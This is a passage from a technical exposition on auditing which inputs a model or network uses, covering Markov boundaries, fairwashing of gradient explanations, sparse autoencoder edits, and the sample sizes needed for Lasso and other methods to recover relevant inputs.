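- If there is only one Markov boundary, each input inside it gets at least the amount of information that it adds to the others.
- A very small change in the distribution never makes the measure jump.

No measure can satisfy all four for an input that belongs to some Markov boundaries but not all. To see why, replace $x_2$ by random noise in a tiny fraction of cases. Now $\{1\}$ is the only Markov boundary, and $x_1$ must get a substantial score. If we put the noise into $x_1$ instead, $\{2\}$ is the only Markov boundary and $x_1$ must get zero. Both altered distributions can be as close to the original as we like, so the score of $x_1$ in the original would have to be close to both values. (Near-copies are identifiable in principle but need many more examples, as a later section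 explains.)

### Two squares

Two inputs can be interchangeable without being copies of each other. Suppose half of the cases fill the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ evenly and have label 0, and the other half fill $[2,3] \times [2,3]$ and have label 1. The rules "$x_1 > 1.5$" and "$x_2 > 1.5$" both fit all the data, but neither input determines the other. If $x_1 = 0.3$, for example, $x_2$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

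The two inputs have a correlation of $12/13$, or about 0.92, but correlation alone does not cause the problem. Two normally distributed inputs can have the same correlation and still produce every combination of values, including those where the two rules disagree. In the squares, a low $x_1$ never occurs with a high $x_2$. Wang and Wang prove that such a gap exists whenever an input belongs to some Markov boundaries but not all: some value of that input and some values of the other inputs each occur, but never together.

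A query can fill the gap. At the point $(0.5, 2.5)$, the rule on $x_1$ returns 0 and the rule on $x_2$ returns 1, so one evaluation separates them. It separates only these two, however. A rule that requires both inputs to exceed 1.5 also fits the data, and so does a rule that requires either one to. Two queries distinguish all four:

| Rule for label 1 | Output at (0.5, 2.5) | Output at (2.5, 0.5) |
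|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 1.5$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2 > 1.5$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both exceed 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either exceeds 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

If the class contains all functions, the network could still do something else at a point that nobody has tried.

Whether the log records scores or only labels also matters. Real networks usually compute a score that changes smoothly, such as $1/(1 + e^{-10(x_1 - 1.5)})$, before turning it into a label. Within the lower square, this score rises from almost zero at $x_1 = 0$ to 0.0067 at $x_1 = 1$. Scores logged to four decimal places would therefore prove that the network uses $x_1$, even though the labels alone would not.

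When several rules fit, the kind of model can influence which one training produces. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared attributions across 24 datasets and found that they can differ substantially between models with identical predictive behavior. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same kind, but much less between models of different kinds, such as a linear model and a tree-based one. The models may really rely on different inputs, so the disagreement doesn't mean that the attribution method failed. Agreement among models of one kind also doesn't show that the data favor their shared answer.

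### Data on a thin surface

With exact copies, the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and leave the rest of the plane empty. Many researchers expect something similar of images and other data with many inputs, namely that realistic cases lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs. Let $h$ be a smooth function that equals zero everywhere on this surface, and change a network $f$ to

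$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \lambda h(x).$$

Adding $\lambda h$ to $f$, where $h$ is zero on the surface containing the data, leaves every output on the surface the same but changes the gradient there to $\nabla f(x) + \lambda \nabla h(x)$. Because $h$ is constant along the surface, $\nabla h$ is perpendicular to it. So the data determine the part of the gradient along the surface but not the perpendicular part.

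*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows how a bank could exploit this. The bank's loan model gives weight 0.9 to gender, coded as 1 or −1, and 0.1 to income, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If taxes are always 40% of income, then $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. A common way to score inputs is to multiply each gradient by its input. For an applicant with an income of 1, this now gives 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, compared with 0.9 or −0.9 for gender, so the bank appears to rely mainly on finances. An auditor who knew of the tax rule could add the two financial scores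 and recover the original 0.1.

Anders and colleagues prove that the same trick works for any classifier and any desired explanation. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and the network has $D$ inputs, there is another classifier that gives the same output as the original everywhere on the surface, but whose gradient explanation, suitably scaled, differs from the desired one by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. With 20 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is 0.02.

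They also built such networks for three standard image datasets by training a copy of each original network to match its outputs while producing explanations in the shape of the number 42. Classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the explanations closely resembled the target on test images too. A single altered network produced manipulated explanations for the gradient, the gradient times the input, and Integrated Gradients.

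Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of each explanation that is perpendicular to the surface. The explanations of the original and altered networks then look similar again, and an attacker who knows of the remedy finds them considerably harder to manipulate. The method requires estimating the directions of the surface from the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one of the datasets. When the two inputs are exact copies, the gradients of $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the remedy turns all three into $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. This result is identifiable from the log, but an auditor can no longer use it to determine which of the two inputs the network uses.

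The ordinary gradients of the altered loan model correctly describe how it would react to a tax figure that didn't match the income, but no applicant has such a figure.

The problem also arises inside a network. Language model researchers often use *sparse autoencoders*, tools that rewrite a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as combinations of thousands of candidate features. They commonly select features that correlate with some behavior and then edit the activations to change that behavior. In October 2026, Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that the correlations generally do not determine what an edit will do. Let $F(a)$ be the output that the rest of the network computes from activations $a$, let $a_0$ be one observed activation, and let $\zeta$ be a direction perpendicular to all differences between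 observed activations. The function

$$F_\zeta(a) = F(a) + \zeta \cdot (a - a_0)$$

agrees with $F$ on every observation. But an edit that adds $u$ to the activations has an effect that differs by $\zeta \cdot u$ between the two functions. If $u$ lies even partly outside the observed directions, we can choose $\zeta$ to make the effect any number at all, so the observations fix neither its size nor its sign. The proposition requires the class of candidates to include such linear additions.

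In Guo, Li and Chen's experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members and so covered at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical edit lay outside those directions, though larger groups might have covered more. An investigator who has the model's weights can avoid this problem by computing gradients. When they switched off single features in four pairings of a model with an autoencoder, gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was an effect. A linear fit to the observations was right in only 17% to 35% of them.

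### When the smallest relevant set is unique

An investigator who has only a log needs conditions under which it can give one answer. For the smallest set of inputs that accounts for the output, in other words the Markov boundary, the usual condition is the *intersection property*. Let $Y$ be the output or target, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be separate groups of inputs. Writing $\perp$ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given", the property states that

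$$Y \perp A \mid (B, C) \ \text{ and } \ Y \perp B \mid (A, C) \;\Rightarrow\; Y \perp (A, B) \mid C.$$

In words, if $A$ adds nothing once we know $B$, and $B$ adds nothing once we know $A$, then neither adds anything beyond $C$. Exact copies and the two squares with their labels violate this, because each input is redundant given the other but we cannot discard both.

If the intersection property holds, there is only one Markov boundary. Suppose there were two, one made up of $A$ and $C$ and the other of $B$ and $C$, where $C$ contains the inputs they share. Given $A$ and $C$, $B$ adds no information, and given $B$ and $C$, $A$ adds none. The intersection property then implies that $C$ alone is enough, so neither set was minimal, as a Markov boundary must be.

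The best-known guarantee of the intersection property is *positivity*, which means every combination of input values has positive probability or density. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, notes that positivity is stronger than necessary. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, found the exact condition for inputs with a continuous density. The regions that contain data may be separate, but lines parallel to the axes must connect them.

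Suppose each of two inputs is redundant given the other. Since $x_1$ adds no information about $Y$ once we know $x_2$, $Y$ has the same distribution in any two possible cases that share the same $x_2$. The same is true of cases that share the same $x_1$. If we can get from any possible case to any other by changing one input at a time, passing only through possible cases, then $Y$ has the same distribution in all of them and neither input carries any information about it.

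The two squares share no value of $x_1$ and no value of $x_2$, so no such route connects them. Adding some cases in $[0,1] \times [2,3]$ would create one. The rules on $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree there, so the labels of the new cases would also show which rule is correct. Boege describes a similar condition for inputs with discrete values, such as 0 and 1. Each value of $x_1$ and each value of $x_2$ is a dot in a graph, and a line joins two dots if the values occur together. If the graph is connected, the intersection property holds for these two inputs and any $Y$. The clinic's two tests from the first section meet this condition because they sometimes disagree, but exact copies don't, because each value of $x_1$ occurs with only one value of $x_2$.

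Wang and Wang give a way to check whether a particular output has only one Markov boundary. An input belongs to every Markov boundary exactly when it still adds information about the output once all the other inputs are known. For a network's own output, this is the same as the dependence on the data described in the previous section. There is a single Markov boundary exactly when these inputs together provide all the information that the full set of inputs provides about the output. The check is difficult with a small sample, because a test that holds all other inputs fixed may miss a real effect and so wrongly suggest that there are several Markov boundaries.

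How often the conditions hold in practice is open to dispute. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) calls them mild and says almost all continuous distributions in biology should meet them. But in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) had found many sets of genes that predicted the outcome as well as possible in data simulated to resemble real gene measurements. The number of these sets fell at first as the sample grew, but stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 samples up to 30,000. Some sets contained others, and removing such duplicates still left 53 to 279. The sets may be exactly interchangeable, or their differences may be too small to detect with 30,000 samples, but a biologist choosing which genes to study faces much the same problem either way.

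A unique Markov boundary may omit some inputs in the full relevant set $S$. For example, the network whose output changes only for a licensed driver under 16 has an empty Markov boundary if no such person exists, because its output is then the same for everyone. If the network is continuous and every combination of inputs has positive density, the Markov boundary equals $S$. An infinite log of exact outputs then determines $f$ everywhere, and therefore $S$.

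### Why the inputs can be identified when the weights cannot

The set $S$ of relevant inputs depends only on the function a network computes, so it is the same for all settings of the weights that compute that function. The weights themselves can never be identified from the network's inputs and outputs. Reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not the function. Flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a unit that uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) also leaves the function unchanged, because $2\tanh(3x_1) = -2\tanh(-3x_1)$. For a layer of ten such units, these two operations give up to $10! \times 2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, settings of the weights that compute the same function.

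*Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) applies this fact to the target problem. It assumes that the target is the output of some network of known design plus random noise, that the inputs have a positive and continuous density on their domain, and that the network is *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that tanh satisfies. Any network with the smallest expected squared error must then equal the average target given the inputs at almost every point in the domain. Two analytic functions that agree at almost every point agree at every point, so all the best-fitting networks compute the same function and have the same relevant set, although their weights may differ greatly.

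Positivity is essential here too. If $x_2$ were a copy of $x_1$, then $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(x_2)$ would both be analytic and fit equally well, but they would have different relevant sets.

Even when $S$ is identifiable, an auditor cannot always read it from the first-layer weights. Dinh and Ho show that in every best-fitting network, each relevant input has first-layer weights at least a fixed distance from zero. But an irrelevant input may also have large weights, for example if they lead to a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Setting the weights of all irrelevant inputs to zero leaves the function unchanged, so there is always a best-fitting network with nonzero first-layer weights for exactly the inputs in $S$. A penalty on the weights can steer training toward such a network when the sample is finite, as a later section describes.

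## How many examples a linear rule needs

An endless log would settle any identifiable question, but real logs are finite, and in the target problem the outcomes are noisy as well. Statisticians understand the cost of this best for a linear rule with independent inputs. Each example has the form

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + w,$$

where $p$ is the number of inputs (the usual letter in statistics for what earlier sections called $d$). Of the unknown weights $\beta_i$, $s$ differ from zero, and the relevant set $S$ contains their positions. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the noise $w$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The set $S$ is identifiable, because $\beta_i = \mathbb{E}[x_i y]$. What remains is the number of examples, $n$.

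*Exact recovery* means that the estimated set $\hat S$ equals $S$, with no input missing or added. An estimate with one wrong input counts as a failure, just as a random set does.

### The Lasso and its threshold

If there are more inputs than examples, infinitely many choices of weights fit the data perfectly, so ordinary least squares can't single out $S$. An investigator who knew $s$ could try every set of $s$ inputs and keep the one that fits best, but there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 inputs from 1,000. The Lasso replaces this search with a penalty on the size of the weights. It chooses the weights $b$ that minimize

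$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(y_k - b \cdot x_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |b_j|,$$

and $\hat S$ contains the inputs whose weights are not zero. A computer can solve this problem quickly even with thousands of inputs.

The penalty grows by $\lambda$ for each unit a weight moves away from zero. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless the average product of its input and the residual (the part of $y$ that the other inputs leave unexplained) exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights, by about $\lambda$ each when the inputs are independent.

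Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found how many examples the Lasso needs. For large problems, it recovers $S$ and the signs of the weights with probability close to 1 if $n$ exceeds

$$2s\log(p - s) + s + 1$$

by a small fixed percentage and the penalty is suitable. If $n$ falls short by a small fixed percentage, the probability is close to 0 for any penalty. Logarithms here are natural. For $p = 1000$ and $s = 10$, the formula gives

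$$2 \cdot 10 \cdot \log(990) + 10 + 1 \approx 149.$$

Increasing the number of inputs $p$ from a thousand to a million raises the requirement to 287, which is less than double. Doubling $s$ to 20 instead raises it slightly more, to 297.

The logarithm comes from the largest of many chance fluctuations. The residual contains noise, plus the part of the relevant inputs that shrinkage has left unexplained. Both look random to an irrelevant input, so its average product with the residual is roughly normal with mean zero and variance

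$$\frac{\lambda^2 s}{n - s - 1} + \frac{\sigma^2 (n - s)}{n^2}.$$

The largest of $p - s$ such products is about $\sqrt{2\log(p-s)}$ standard deviations from zero, which is 3.7 for a thousand inputs and 5.3 for a million. This product must stay below $\lambda$ to keep every irrelevant input out. If $\lambda$ is large enough to make the noise term negligible, the condition becomes $2s\log(p-s) < n - s - 1$, which is Wainwright's threshold.

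The noise limits how small the penalty $\lambda$ can be, although it doesn't appear in the threshold. For the noise term to be negligible, $\lambda$ must be large compared with $\sigma\sqrt{\log(p-s)/n}$. The *minimum-weight condition* requires the smallest nonzero weight in absolute value, $\beta_{\min}$, to be large compared with $\lambda$, because shrinkage may otherwise remove it. The figure of 149 examples therefore holds only for strong weights. With that many examples and $\sigma = 1$, the square root is about 0.22, so the Lasso has practically no chance of finding a weight of 0.1 without also admitting irrelevant inputs.

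Wainwright checked the threshold in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 inputs. The success rate rose rapidly from zero near the predicted number of examples, and more sharply in the larger problems. (For correlated inputs the Lasso also needs the irrepresentable condition, which the next section explains.)

### A limit for every method

A better method than the Lasso might need fewer than 149 examples. To find out how many fewer, we can use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that extends the two-point argument of the previous section to many candidates. Suppose that the truth is one of $M$ equally likely candidates, and that the data carry an amount of information $I$ about which one it is. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state the inequality as

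$$\Pr(\text{error}) \geq 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

The uncertainty at the start is $\log M$. Unless the data remove nearly all of it, any method will often be wrong.

Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran apply this to the linear rule in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (2008). They first make the problem easier by telling the investigator that there are $s$ relevant inputs, each with weight $\beta_{\min}$. Any limit for the easier problem also holds for the original. The candidates are then the $\binom{p}{s}$ possible sets of relevant inputs. For 10 relevant inputs out of 1,000, $\log M$ is 53.9.

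The next step is to bound the information in one example. Set $\sigma^2 = 1$, which loses nothing because only the ratio of weights to noise matters. For given inputs, $y$ varies because of the noise and because we don't know $S$, and its variance is on average $1 + s\beta_{\min}^2(1 - s/p)$. The information that $y$ carries about $S$ is the entropy of $y$ minus the entropy of the noise. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the greatest entropy, so one example carries at most

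$$\tfrac12 \log\bigl(1 + s\beta_{\min}^2(1 - s/p)\bigr).$$

With $\beta_{\min} = 1$ this is 1.19. Since $n$ examples carry at most $n$ times as much, reliable recovery requires

$$n > \frac{\log\binom{p}{s} - 1}{\tfrac12 \log\bigl(1 + s\beta_{\min}^2(1 - s/p)\bigr)} \approx \frac{52.9}{1.19} \approx 44.$$

The proof needs independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, but they don't have to be normally distributed. For example, each input can be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

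Part of the large gap between 44 and 149 reflects the difficulty of computation. Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, proved that an exhaustive search over all sets of size $s$ succeeds once $n$ exceeds a constant times the larger of $s\log(p/s)$ and $\log(p-s)/\beta_{\min}^2$. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2025), in *The Price of Sparsity*, summarize later results for weights that are all 0 or 1. With too few examples, recovery is impossible. With more than about $2s\log(p-s)$, the Lasso succeeds in practical time. In between, there are enough examples for recovery, but researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can achieve it. When weights are weak enough that $s\beta_{\min}^2$ stays constant as the problem grows, Wang and colleagues note that no method can improve on the Lasso by more than a constant factor.

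### The smallest weight

Wang and colleagues derive a second limit by giving away even more. Tell the investigator every weight and the position of every relevant input except the one with the smallest weight. There are still $p - s + 1$ places where it could be, and an example carries little information about it if its weight is small. Reliable recovery therefore also requires

$$n > \frac{\log(p - s + 1) - 1}{\tfrac12\log\bigl(1 + \beta_{\min}^2\bigl(1 - \tfrac{1}{p-s+1}\bigr)\bigr)}.$$

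For $p = 1000$, $s = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$, the two limits are as follows, and the larger one applies.

| Smallest weight | Limit from finding the whole set | Limit from finding the last input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 7 |
| 1 | 44 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 1,121 | 1,187 |
| 0.05 | 4,330 | 4,730 |

Halving the smallest weight from 2 to 1 raises the number of examples needed by about half, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples that number. For small weights, $\log(1 + \beta_{\min}^2)$ is close to $\beta_{\min}^2$, so the second limit is roughly proportional to $\log(p-s)/\beta_{\min}^2$. The same rule applies to any average. The error of an average over $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many examples.

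Large weights on some inputs don't make a small weight on another easier to detect. Wang and colleagues point out that exact recovery can be arbitrarily hard even when the total signal is arbitrarily strong, because one weight can be very small. If a lending rule relies heavily on income and slightly on gender, a log that is easily long enough to show that the rule uses income may be far too short to show that it uses gender.

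Inputs that are usually zero, such as counts of particular words, can raise the requirement further, because an example carries little information about $S$ if all its relevant inputs are zero. The increase depends on the average number of relevant inputs that are nonzero in an example. Chaabouni and Gamarnik find that if this average grows with the size of the problem, the requirement increases by a factor of $\log s$ divided by the logarithm of the average. With 100 relevant inputs, each nonzero in a tenth of the examples, the average is 10 and the formula gives a factor of 2. If the average falls toward zero quickly enough, the limits of Wang and colleagues become much larger.

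### Recovering part of the set

An investigator may be content with most of $S$, but this doesn't always take fewer examples. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, studied rules in which every weight is 0 or 1, the noise is weak compared with the total signal, and $s$ is well below $\sqrt p$. They found a single threshold,

$$n^* = \frac{2s\log(p/s)}{\log(1 + s/\sigma^2)}.$$

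Slightly above it, the best method recovers almost all of $S$. Slightly below it, no method can recover even a small fixed fraction.

For large problems, $n^*$ equals the total uncertainty about $S$ divided by the most information that one example can provide. An example provides this maximum only if we can do no better than guess after seeing the earlier ones. If $n^*$ examples are just enough to remove all the uncertainty, each must provide the maximum, so we can still do no better than guess after the second-last example.

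Recovery is more gradual when $s$ is a fixed fraction of $p$. Reeves and Gastpar (2010), in *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, define a method's error $D$ as the larger of the share of relevant inputs it misses and the share of its selected inputs that are irrelevant. If $n$ is also proportional to $p$ and the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed, even the best method makes a constant fraction of errors, however large $p$ is. When the nonzero weights stay above some minimum size, reducing $D$ toward zero requires $n/p$ to grow at least in proportion to $\log(1/D)$.

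When many inputs are relevant, the Lasso also starts selecting irrelevant inputs before it has found all the relevant ones. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) simulated 1,000 independent inputs, of which 200 had weight 4, with noise of variance 1 and 1,010 examples. On average, as the penalty was gradually lowered, only 32 relevant inputs entered before the first irrelevant one, and by the time all 200 were in, 15% of the selected inputs were irrelevant. Ordinary least squares, which can be used here because there are slightly more examples than inputs, almost always gives the 200 relevant inputs the largest weights.

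This fits Wainwright's formula, by which this case needs about 2,875 examples. Su and colleagues proved that when a fixed fraction of the inputs is relevant and $n$ is proportional to $p$, no value of the penalty makes both kinds of error small. The trade-off holds even without noise, because the part of the signal that shrinkage leaves unexplained acts like noise.

### Good prediction with the wrong inputs

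The usual way to choose the penalty is cross-validation, which fits the rule to part of the data and measures its prediction error on the rest. But the penalty that minimizes prediction error can fail to recover $S$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved this in a very favorable case, with only one relevant input and all inputs independent. As the numbers of inputs and examples grow, the Lasso with the penalty that predicts best selects the wrong set with probability approaching 1.

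The penalty that gives the most accurate predictions can select mostly irrelevant inputs. A rough calculation illustrates this with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 examples, noise of variance 1 and a single relevant input with weight 1. A penalty of 0.126 keeps out all the irrelevant inputs in about 94% of datasets, but it also shrinks the true weight to about 0.874. The expected squared prediction error on new cases is then 1.017, compared with 1 for the true rule. Lowering the penalty to about 0.083 reduces the error to its minimum, 1.0095, because shrinking the true weight less helps more than the tiny false weights hurt. But this lower penalty also lets in eight or nine irrelevant inputs on average, along with the relevant one.

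Prediction error is equally insensitive to missing inputs. Dropping an input with weight 0.05 from the true rule adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the expected squared error.

In *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023) extended the result to correlated normal inputs and several relevant inputs, provided that $s$ is small compared with $\log p$. They also proved that the penalty chosen by cross-validation approaches the best one for prediction as the data grow, so cross-validation has the same fault. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that a larger penalty can fix it. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, an alternative called the extended Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each selected input, performed well, especially with many inputs.

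The review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes that a few extra inputs are usually acceptable for prediction if their weights are small. But if an auditor reports $\hat S$ as the list of inputs a decision depends on, each extra input is an error in that list.

### Fitting a linear rule to a network

Auditors often fit a simple rule, called a surrogate, to a network's outputs, as LIME does. The theory above then applies only in part. A network with fixed weights has no noise, but it is rarely linear, so we can write

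$$f(x) = a + \beta \cdot x + r(x),$$

where $a + \beta \cdot x$ is the linear rule with the smallest expected squared error and $r(x)$ is its misfit. For example, let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal inputs. The best linear rule is $x_1$, and the misfit is $x_2x_3$, with variance 1. The Lasso treats this misfit much as it would treat noise. If the network computed $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ instead, the standard deviation of the misfit would double, and the weight on $x_1$ would be as hard to find as one half its size with the original misfit.

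However, the exact thresholds are only a guide, because the theorems assume noise that doesn't depend on the inputs, and the misfit does. The auditor also can't reduce the misfit by averaging repeated runs of the same case.

More examples lead the Lasso toward the relevant set of the surrogate, which may be smaller than that of the network. In the example it is $\{1\}$, although the network depends on all three inputs. The error goes in one direction only, as long as the inputs are independent. If $f$ doesn't depend on $x_j$, then $\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f(X)\,x_j] = 0$, so a nonzero weight in the best linear rule proves that the network uses the input. A weight of zero proves nothing, since the input may act only through an interaction. (A later section deals with such nonlinear rules.)

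Prediction guarantees are more robust than selection guarantees when the linear model is wrong. *High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) says there is "little reason to believe that the linear model is correct" in practice, and shows that the Lasso can still predict about as well as the best linear rule with a limited total weight. But this result does not show whether the inputs the Lasso selects are the ones the network uses.

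The lower limits don't carry over directly either, because the Fano calculation relies on noise to limit the information in each example. Reeves and colleagues point out that without noise, a single example identifies $S$ if all weights are 0 or 1, since two different sets of normally distributed inputs practically never have exactly the same sum. If the weights are unknown but $s$ is known, $s + 1$ examples are enough in principle, because a wrong set of $s$ inputs can fit $s$ examples perfectly but practically never fits another. To use either fact, the auditor must know that the network is exactly linear and search an enormous number of sets. The outputs must also be extremely precise, since distinguishing $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets by one number takes at least 24 digits.

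Many logs contain only a yes or a no. *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2015) compares the full output of a noisy linear rule with its sign alone. When there are few relevant inputs and the signal is weak, recording only the sign increases the number of examples needed by a factor of only $\pi/2$, or about 1.6. The increase can be much larger when the signal is strong. If a fixed fraction of the $p$ inputs is relevant, the sign requires at least on the order of $p\sqrt{\log p}$ examples, while the full output requires only on the order of $p$.

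Finally, the statistician's assumption that $s$ is small becomes a claim about the network, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it holds. A network may use all 1,000 inputs, most of them very slightly. The relevant set then contains all of them, and the minimum-weight condition fails. The Lasso can still list the stronger linear effects. With 5,000 examples and a misfit of variance 1, a penalty high enough to exclude chance effects is about $\sqrt{2\log(1000)/5000} \approx 0.05$, so the list will usually omit inputs with weights well below that. An auditor should report this cutoff with the list.

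An auditor who can query the network can at least make the inputs independent by drawing each one separately. With text, the auditor can do this by removing parts of a prompt at random, as a later section describes. In the records problem, the auditor has to work with whatever correlations the log contains.

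## Correlated inputs

Correlations between inputs in a log can harm an audit in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. They raise the number of examples needed to tell inputs apart. They can make a particular method fail no matter how many examples are available. They also change what some importance scores measure, so even a perfectly estimated score can be misleading.

### Telling near-copies apart

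Suppose an investigator knows that the target is either $y = x_1 + w$ or $y = x_2 + w$. The noise $w$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the two inputs are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The best method is to pick the input that fits better, meaning the one with the smaller sum of squared errors. If the truth is $x_1$, and $d_k$ is the difference $x_1 - x_2$ in example $k$, the errors are $w_k$ for the first candidate and $w_k + d_k$ for the second. The investigator picks the wrong one when

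$$\sum_k (w_k + d_k)^2 < \sum_k w_k^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \sum_k w_k d_k < -\tfrac12 \sum_k d_k^2.$$

Let $D = \sum_k d_k^2$. For given inputs, $\sum_k w_k d_k$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2 D$, so the probability of a mistake is $\Phi\bigl(-\sqrt{D}/(2\sigma)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Each $d_k^2$ is $2(1-\rho)$ on average, so $D$ is about $2n(1-\rho)$. For a 5% risk of a mistake, this gives

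$$n \approx \frac{5.4\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the investigator needs about 54 examples to tell which input matters at a correlation of 0.9, 541 at 0.99 and 5,411 at 0.999. The number grows because only the difference between the inputs carries information about which one matters, and highly correlated inputs rarely differ by much.

If both inputs' weights are unknown, the same factor affects how precisely they can be estimated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the standard result that any unbiased estimate of the difference between the two weights has a variance of at least $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$. The corresponding bound for the sum of the weights is $2\sigma^2/(n(1+\rho))$, which is 199 times smaller at a correlation of 0.99. Estimating the joint effect of two near-copies therefore takes far less logged data than estimating how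 that effect is divided between them.

One exception is a noiseless network that the auditor knows to be either $f(x) = x_1$ or $f(x) = x_2$. A single recorded case with $x_1 \neq x_2$ shows which function it is, because the output equals only one of the inputs. Continuous inputs differ in practically every case. The auditor may need more cases if the inputs are yes-or-no fields, since two evenly split fields with a correlation of 0.99 differ in only one case out of 200.

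Correlation again increases the number of examples needed when the auditor doesn't know the form of the network and fits a linear surrogate. As the previous section explained, the surrogate's misfit acts much like noise, so the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the variance of the misfit divided by $1-\rho$.

### When the Lasso picks the wrong inputs

The Lasso can also fail when the data contain more than enough information. To recover $S$ and the signs of the weights reliably, it needs the *irrepresentable condition*. Let $C_{SS}$ contain the correlations among the relevant inputs, and let $C_{jS}$ contain those between an irrelevant input $j$ and the relevant ones. The condition is

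$$\bigl|\,C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\,\bigr| < 1 \quad \text{for every irrelevant input } j.$$

This condition can be checked with a linear regression that predicts the irrelevant input from the relevant ones. The regression coefficients, with the sign reversed for each input that has a negative weight in the true rule, must add up to a total between $-1$ and $1$.

For example, let $y = x_1 + x_2 + w$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, and let an irrelevant input $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Regressing $x_3$ on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a coefficient of 0.6 for each. Both true weights are positive, so the total is 1.2 and the condition fails. The relevant set is still identifiable because no input is a linear combination of the other two. Without noise, ordinary least squares would find all three weights exactly from three examples.

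The Lasso fails here because of shrinkage. Suppose there are so many examples that chance fluctuations vanish, and the Lasso gives $x_3$ zero weight. The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $\lambda$ each, which leaves $\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$ unexplained. The average product of this remainder with $x_3$ is $0.6\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.2\lambda$. An input's weight stays at zero only if this product is at most $\lambda$, so $x_3$ gets a nonzero weight. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because $1.2\lambda$ is still larger than $\lambda$.

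With a finite sample, noise may push the product back below $\lambda$, but it is equally likely to push it up. In *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit*, Tardivel and Bogdan (2018) sharpen a result of Wainwright's by showing that if the total exceeds 1 and the noise is symmetric, the Lasso recovers the signs with probability at most one half, whatever the penalty. Without noise the probability is zero. In *Lasso-Type Recovery of Sparse Representations for High-Dimensional Data*, Meinshausen and Yu (2009) state that no way of adjusting the penalty makes the probability approach 1 as the sample grows.

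An investigator cannot check the condition from the correlations alone, because it also depends on the signs of the unknown weights. If the true rule were $x_1 - x_2$, the two coefficients would cancel and the Lasso could correctly exclude $x_3$. Modest correlations can also add up. Four independent relevant inputs with positive weights, each with a correlation of 0.3 with the same irrelevant input, again give a total of 1.2.

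A single relevant input with one near-copy never violates the condition. At a correlation of 0.99, the total is 0.99, just inside the limit, so the Lasso finds the right input given enough examples. It needs many, but as derived above, so does every other method.

In the example with $x_3$, the failure is easy to repair. With unlimited data, the Lasso gives weights of $1 - 1.43\lambda$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $0.71\lambda$ to $x_3$. When $\lambda = 0.05$, these are 0.93, 0.93 and 0.04. The weights are nearly right, so although the Lasso wrongly includes $x_3$, discarding all weights below 0.1 would recover $S$.

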